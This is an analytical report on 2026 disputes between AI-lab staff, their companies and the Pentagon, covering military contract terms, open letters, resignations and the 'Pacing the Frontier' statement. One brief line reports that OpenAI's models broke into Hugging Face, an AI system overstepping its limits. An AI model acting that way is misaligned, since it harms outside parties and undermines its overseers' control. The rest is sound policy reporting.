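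### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its chief executive explained its dispute with the Pentagon on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wanted to keep two uses out of its contracts.

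The first red line was mass domestic surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. These red lines were far narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the Maven signers had wanted from Google.

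The Pentagon insisted on contract wording that allowed "any lawful use" of a model. This did not satisfy Amodei, because much of the surveillance he was worried about is still legal. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

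The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, the broadcaster DW reported. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, officials mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. They also feared that Anthropic might question a use at a critical moment, though the company said it would not.

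If both sides were sincere, the restrictions would have limited the military little in practice, and the dispute was about who could enforce them. The last exchange of drafts suggests this too. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's proposed compromise, which it said came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

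### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused, and to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers said they belonged to no AI company or political group. They verified every signature but let signers stay anonymous.

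The letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the numbers at 573 and 93 two days later, and by 10 March the total was nearly 900. Google's parent company had almost 200,000 employees, so the February signers were about 0.3 per cent of its workforce, compared with 5 per cent of Google's staff for the Maven letter. At OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees, they were about 1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the letter was only days old and mainly concerned people who work on AI. Separately, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups had called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's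 advances.

The signers had described the first version of the example above, in which companies give in only because each expects the others to. But they could only show executives where staff stood, since staff do not sign contracts. They wrote that they hoped their leaders would stand together, and did not say what they would do if their leaders didn't. They also could not deny the Pentagon every substitute for Claude, since Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted its terms. Officials did not see xAI's Grok as a full replacement, however, so OpenAI's and Google's decisions still mattered.

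That same Thursday, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic. He also said he was seeking a deal for classified work. This was a problem for the signers because a company can share a rival's red lines and still win the contract by accepting weaker wording.

### OpenAI signs, then revises

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, and that it opposed the supply-chain designation. Altman's approach resembled the letter's in seeking one set of terms for the whole industry. But by signing first he gave the Pentagon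 a replacement for Claude, which weakened Anthropic's position in any further talks.

OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. Some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording on surveillance. OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

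OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible. Brown thought the update addressed this, but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. The Intercept (2026), however, argued that the company's changing explanations raised more doubts about how far it would go to please the government.

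Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. Kalinowski said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

The episode supports part of the theory behind the letter. Breaking ranks hurt OpenAI, partly because its critics could take their business to the company that had not done so. The damage was too small to make OpenAI give up the contract, but it led to a revision within three days. The customers who left probably did as much to bring about that revision as the staff who signed the letter.

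Employees of the two companies acted together again on 9 March. A few hours after Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the designation, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief in support of the company. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The signatories included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not.

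### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Google had not yet signed for classified use. The fullest record of the effort to stop it from signing is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, who worked there as a research scientist at the time. It is one person's account, and Turner criticises several people who have not told their side.

In January, after federal immigration agents killed two people, Turner began looking for a way to stop Google from selling cloud services to their agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition about these sales. Turner doubted that it would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought it would care a great deal if a few stars did. He settled on Dean, Google's thirtieth employee and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

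In February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch some weeks later, and by then the Pentagon's ultimatum had changed the campaign's subject.

Turner first looked for help outside the company. On 25 February he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had backed the Maven protesters in 2018, declined through his office to make a statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, agreed to ask the association for one, and its interim director promised to poll members. According to Turner, the association never held the poll or issued a statement. The director gave several reasons, including a lack of time before Friday's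 deadline, but Google did not sign for another two months.

Inside Google he had more success. He posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel asking the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues added a heart to it. He noted their names and approached them privately, because he understood that Google discouraged organising through its large channels. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition to Dean. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, which cites an early count of more than 100 signatories, says they wanted Google to bar the use of Gemini to surveil American citizens or to operate autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted the limit to Americans, which matched Anthropic's red line but conceded protection for everyone else before any bargaining had begun.

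When Anthropic sued, Turner recruited Dean and seven other signers for the court brief, nearly half of the 18 from DeepMind. The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than Google. A New York Times article of 18 March, which Turner reprints in part, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018 after the protest there, and that the new signatures had added to their fear that it might back out again.

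Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He did not believe them, and circulated a memo explaining why Google probably would. He also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative. It proposed contract language and a seven-member review body, appointed by Google's chief scientist, to advise on government contracts. Google Cloud would have two of the seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but would have to disclose that to all AI staff in a yearly report.

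Turner brought the proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. When Turner asked the two senior staff to decide either way, they stopped replying. At 11.45 one night in late April, he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed.

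By Turner's account, no one with authority over the contract ever turned him down on the merits. The campaign stalled because each person who could have acted passed the matter on or let it drop. Turner had wanted to rely on Dean alone. He reasoned that Google could break up a larger group by offering its senior members retention bonuses, whereas Dean's departure by itself might cripple Gemini. But this meant the plan would fail if Dean declined.

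Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that such a threat would probably have won at least one binding clause. This is weak evidence, because Pichai could have heard the threat and decided that good relations with the government mattered more. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so success would have required Google to walk away from the deal.

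### Google signs

On 27 April, as news of the negotiations leaked, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on a new letter to Pichai. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that about 600 employees signed it at first, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who gave their names. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total was around 1,000 by early May.

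These signers drew a different line from the one in February. They asked Google to reject all classified work, arguing that nothing else could guarantee it would avoid harmful uses. A company cannot easily check what a customer does on a secret network, but the demand also ruled out uses that Anthropic had been willing to support. Turner thought it was the wrong line but signed because he preferred it to none. A week later, staff at DeepMind's British offices sought recognition for two unions to end all use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). By then employees were making at least three different demands.

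Google had signed anyway. In a statement carried by 9to5Google, it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. It added that it still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. A memo to staff about military partnerships took the same tone but did not explicitly mention the agreement, and some employees did not know about the deal or the letter.

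Hassabis had earlier defended the company's direction, arguing that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. After Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google now considers whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, according to Turner. Some evidence suggests that this review is real. In February Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported. The contest had an obvious purpose, which a general permission to use Gemini lacks. Turner gives Google credit for leaving, but argues that it cannot weigh benefits against harms when the government need not disclose how it uses Gemini.

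Meanwhile, the Pentagon had found substitutes, and by the start of May it had agreements with Google and six other AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. Its AI chief said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Each company that signed made it easier for the next, which could say it was only following industry practice. Google also received less public criticism than OpenAI had, though lawyers thought Google's terms were weaker. The DeepMind researcher suspected that the company was hoping people had moved on.

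### What the two contracts bind the government to do

OpenAI has published part of its contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of Google's, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main passages. The table compares the two companies' terms, using OpenAI's as revised in March.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
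| Surveillance of Americans | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for it, even with data bought from brokers | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
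| Safety filters | OpenAI runs them at its own discretion | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| The company's remedy | It may end the contract if the government breaks the terms | It has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |

The main difference is that OpenAI's contract uses "shall not" where Google's uses "should not". The Pentagon would break its contract if it deliberately used OpenAI's models to monitor Americans, but doing the same with Gemini would only disregard a shared statement of intent, which experts told Nolan creates no enforceable duty. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, said Google's terms would let the government do anything lawful. Google's sentence is also ambiguous, because the words about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, the parties agreed only that somebody should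 supervise mass surveillance, not that it should never happen.

OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger but has gaps. A programme aimed at foreigners might collect Americans' data without "intentionally" targeting them. The clause also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", so it could be read as forbidding only what is already illegal. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undercut these assurances.

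The weapons clause restricts less, because it holds the Pentagon to its own policy, which does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules as they stand today, although in the published extract only the weapons directive carries a date. OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud, since a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The DeepMind researcher says today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. But Project Maven's software helps choose targets without being inside a weapon, so keeping a model in the cloud does not rule out its use in targeting.

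Enforcing a red line therefore depends largely on whether the company can see how its model is used. OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the system and that its engineers with security clearances will be involved. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers to an isolated military network and sees nothing afterwards. Even a company with firm red lines may not know whether its customer has crossed them. Amodei has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

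Neither contract includes the term Anthropic had asked for, an exclusion of both uses regardless of what the law allows. Congress could impose that exclusion by statute, but it had not done so when Google signed. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warned that without such a law the contracts could remain open to loopholes.

### The people who left

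Turner left on 9 June without another job. He wrote in July that he knew of only one other person who had left Google over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, comes from Mayrhofer's parting comments.

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had also objected to Project Nimbus, stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. In her farewell letter, which Biddle quotes, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and urged them to "stay human". Unlike most of the protesters, she had come to oppose the race to build general-purpose AI as well as the military's use of AI.

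Including Kalinowski, four people publicly tied their resignations to these contracts, compared with about a dozen over Maven. Others may have left quietly. All four resigned after their companies had signed, when leaving could embarrass the employer but they could no longer threaten to resign over that contract.

Dean is harder to classify. He left Google on 5 August, although Pichai tried to keep him, and Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge. But Turner acknowledged that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon. Several other prominent researchers left at the same time, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes DeepMind's troubles to the causes in its title. If Dean left over the contract, he left more than three months after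 Google signed it.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

The government carried out two of its three threats against Anthropic. It cancelled the company's contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. The military and its contractors had six months to stop using Claude. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, at first claimed that contractors must drop Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic would then have lost many of its largest business customers. According to Turner, Hegseth backed down on this point, but customers were already wondering whether the government would punish them.

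A penalty like this changes the incentives for every other company. In the example at the start of this section, a company that expected its rival to refuse would lose $50 million by signing, so it refused as well. If the government also imposes a loss of $100 million on anyone who refuses, signing becomes cheaper whatever the rival does. Google's managers could now argue that refusal carried serious legal and business risks, and cite Anthropic as proof.

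The same reasoning is the best argument for the companies to refuse together. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because other companies were ready to replace it. It could hardly have barred OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once without losing access to most of the best American models. But nobody has tested this, because OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline.

The courts have disagreed about whether the punishment was legal. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government was punishing the company for its speech. In August a federal court there ruled one of two parallel designations unconstitutional on that ground, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold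 the other designation, which rests on a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This could affect other companies too, because a lab can enforce a red line only if it keeps some control over its model after the sale. OpenAI's claim to have stronger safeguards than Google rests largely on the control it says it has kept. If such control is a reason to exclude a supplier, a company that wants to keep the Pentagon's business has a reason to give up that control, as Google largely did.

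## The view that frontier researchers can steer their employers

Alex Turner's plan at Google rested on the belief that the company would do a great deal to keep a few star researchers. Many people in AI hold a version of this view. They argue that a lab has to keep the best researchers content because they are so scarce, so researchers can change its policies without a strike or a sit-in.

### Belfield's account of bargaining power

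Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge made the fullest version of this argument soon after the Maven protest. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he surveyed six years of campaigns and asked why several had succeeded. He opened by quoting Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around," so individual researchers "have a lot of power."

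Belfield writes of bargaining power, which is leverage combined with the ability to avoid or absorb one's own costs in a dispute. He went through five conditions that affect it and judged that four favoured AI staff:

- Online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot live off its stock while staff withhold their labour. Consumer brands also suffer more from bad publicity than a firm like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients.
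- The work depends on highly skilled people who are hard to replace.
- Demand for those people exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- AI staff seemed willing to act on their objections. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all tech workers.
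- The structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

The clearest case in his survey of scarcity giving researchers influence involves KAIST, a South Korean university. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon declared that it would not work on such weapons. Fifty people were enough to get this declaration, although KAIST may have given up little that it had planned to do.

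Belfield expected the advantage to be temporary. Governments were funding more doctoral places, and a PhD in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so students who started when he was writing have now graduated. He also thought newcomers might share less of the culture that had held a small field together, and that companies would need less skill as they shifted from research to applications.

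Judging by pay, the very top researchers still seem to be scarce. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), Curi reports that competition in 2025 pushed offers to the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. But Belfield's argument was about the whole field, and these offers are weak evidence about the bargaining power of the thousands of other people who work at a lab.

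He also suggested, in an appendix, that AI staff might be "veto players", people who must agree before a policy can change. Google's classified contract counts against this. Hundreds of employees objected and the company signed anyway, so they could at most make the decision harder.

### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

No AI workforce has beaten its employer as completely as OpenAI's did in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reports that Greg Brockman, the president, lost his seat as chairman and quit the same day. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and both men came back. Catacora (2023), in *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*, puts the final number of signatories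 at over 730, about 95 per cent of the company. Altman returned as chief executive five days after he was fired.

Microsoft made the threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there and that colleagues could join them. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) lists headlines about Nadella's announcement at 12.17 a.m. on Monday and the staff's threat to quit at 6.49 a.m. If everyone who made the threat had left, about 40 employees would have remained. People who resign in protest usually have to find another job and leave friends behind, but these employees could expect to keep their work, their colleagues and their bosses.

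They also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025), a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. The sale was unlikely to survive a long crisis, and a mass departure would have wrecked it, but the staff were betting that the board would yield first. Most campaigns since Maven have asked people to risk their income for a principle. At OpenAI, loyalty to Altman and financial interest both favoured signing, which helps to explain why 95 per cent signed when only about 5 per cent of Google's staff had signed the Maven letter.

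The revolt counts against the hope that researchers will make labs more careful. The directors' complaints were partly about safety. In Hagey's account, they had discovered that Altman misrepresented whether some enhancements to GPT-4 had received safety approval. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a stated duty to humanity and was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests, but the staff forced it to back down when it tried.

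Altman's reinstatement also owed more to the number of employees who demanded it than to the scarcity of their skills. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the most sought-after researchers in the world, had given a fellow director documents about what he saw as Altman's lies, and he voted to dismiss him. If scarce talent alone conferred power, Sutskever should have had more than anyone, but within three days he had signed the employees' letter against his own board and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

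Investors, including Microsoft and Thrive Capital, were also pressing the board, so the staff were not the only reason it gave way. But the company would have been worth very little without its employees, and the board seems very unlikely to have given way so fast without the letter.

### The letter for SB 1047

Ten months later, lab employees backed SB 1047, a California bill that most of their employers opposed. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that, after amendments, the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

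On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of those four companies and others published a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that companies could reasonably be expected to test for such dangers. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings.

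Researchers have leverage over a lab because they can leave it, but they had nothing to withhold from a governor. The signers also did not threaten to quit if their employers kept lobbying against the bill. They were speaking as experts, and Belfield argues separately that policymakers are more likely to follow experts who are united and have no equally credible opponents. The field was split on SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, the former Google scientist from the Maven emails, and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. A governor who wanted to veto the bill could therefore cite eminent researchers who opposed it.

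### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 lab staff tried again with a request that far more of the industry could support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

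The signers wanted a slowdown to be possible later but were not yet asking for one. Because the letter used the word "pace", people who would have refused to call for a pause could sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), admired this as a way of attracting many signers while still saying enough.

There were 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 1,224 by the 29th, and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a count. They included some of the most senior people in the industry:

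- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann;
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer;
- Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google;
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI;
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence.

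Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so not all of them were scarce researchers. Nearly a quarter of the signers were anonymous, including some at the two companies that had endorsed the statement.

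### Washington's response

The administration was already intervening in the industry when the statement came out. Export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). So the government could hold back an American model, but it had no agreed way to check what a foreign lab was doing or to apply the same limits to every company at once.

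Altman told reporters the day after publication that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models, though CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the text. On 29 September OpenAI and other companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Both measures were domestic and voluntary.

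Trump opposed the international part of the request, telling the United Nations on 22 September that his government would refuse any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. A week earlier, David Sacks, the investor Trump had chosen to advise him on AI, had dismissed the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly attacked the company's safety practices.

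In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws responded to the request by calling on all frontier labs to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

### Whether a letter signed by chief executives is dissent

The Maven signers wanted something their chief executive did not want to give them. By contrast, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* himself, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Support was also highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. Andrew Trask, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first evening, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind (figures reprinted by Mowshowitz). If the statement had been a protest, one would expect a larger share of staff to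 sign where managers were resisting.

Some critics think it served the companies. The technology writer Brian Merchant argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that stories about all-powerful AI position Anthropic and OpenAI to make enormous profits. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, and the companies benefit if investors believe that. A government scheme for pacing development might also protect the companies already ahead by making it harder for newcomers to catch up.

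Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. He is probably right about his colleagues, many of whom have worried about AI for years. But the staff can be sincere while their employers also expect to benefit, and a company's endorsement is better judged by what the company gives up. Endorsing this statement required giving up very little, since it asked only the government to act. Four days before the statement appeared, other companies had published a letter defending models whose weights anyone can download, which are much harder to pace once released, and OpenAI later signed that letter too.

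The request may have been so undemanding because executives helped to write it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, called the statement progress but criticized its "softpedaling". He assumed that each company's communications team had fought over the wording. A statement drafted without the companies would probably have been blunter but drawn far fewer signatures.

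The signers mainly reply that no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that no single actor was willing to stop. A lab that paused would lose customers and staff to a less careful rival, and the world might be no safer. On this view, it would be pointless for researchers to make only their own employer stop, and both worried engineers and chief executives have good reason to sign a joint call for rules that bind everyone.

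A lab can do a good deal on its own, short of a general halt. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and Mowshowitz thinks labs would gain by moving more of their own resources into safety work. Labs can also start talking to one another without waiting for Washington. Schulman wrote beside his signature that he would like them to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. They could at least ask the government for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that they might need it, because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law.

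*Pacing the Frontier* is weak evidence that researchers steer their employers. It does show that well over a thousand people at rival labs were willing to express the same fear under their own names. It may also have made it easier for executives to admit they shared that fear.

### The donation and the state bills

When OpenAI endorsed the statement, its president was still due to give another $25 million to a group that fights AI regulation. Researchers and an executive disagreed here, and the researchers won.

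The group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms, and has campaigned against those who favour stricter rules. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), Brockman and his wife promised it $50 million. Some OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the group. At the end of September 2026, news broke that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second half. He called it "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

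*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages, and its headline credits the employees. Emarat Al Youm (2026), an Emirati newspaper, attributed the reversal to fear of losing talented staff to Anthropic. That is plausible, because Anthropic offered Brockman's critics similar work and politics they liked better, much as Microsoft had offered Altman's supporters similar work in 2023. Brockman said only that the gift had become a nuisance and did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, as one would expect from a person yielding to pressure.

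The concession was small in other ways. The money was the couple's own, so OpenAI lost nothing when they kept it. Leading the Future still had the first $25 million and other backers, including Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. The group had already spent tens of millions of dollars by the time Brockman backed out, about five weeks before the election. In late October, The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) still contrasted his signature on a safety accord with the candidates he had paid to help.

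OpenAI also changed its own lobbying, which matters more. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped to push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. A source close to the Trump administration also attributed the change to the researchers, and complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI. Curi also reports that, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal.

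OpenAI gave her a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. The summer's incidents make this at least partly believable. People close to the companies said, less flatteringly, that the public was turning against AI, some regulation looked inevitable, and executives wanted to influence the rules while they still could. Backing a bill at the last moment fits this account well, because a company that expects to lose can win some goodwill by changing sides.

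These explanations could all be true. An executive who already suspects regulation is coming has little reason to fight valued researchers over it. The staff probably made OpenAI change its position sooner, and may have decided which bills it supported. It is much less likely that they could have made it accept rules its executives thought would badly damage the business.

### The dismissals of October 2026

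On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI fired three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

OpenAI accused the three staffers it fired of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its policies, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (CNA, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information*, 2026). Sinkewicz (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly gave confidential information to such an organisation. OpenAI said they had broken the "deep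 level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. The three say they were fired in retaliation for speaking up, as Huo reported.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A lab has good reasons to keep some secrets even from friendly evaluators, since a leaked weakness could help an attacker. But sharing information about risk with independent experts is close to what the right-to-warn signers wanted companies to allow. Employees who had just watched colleagues lose their jobs would probably hesitate to share it, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

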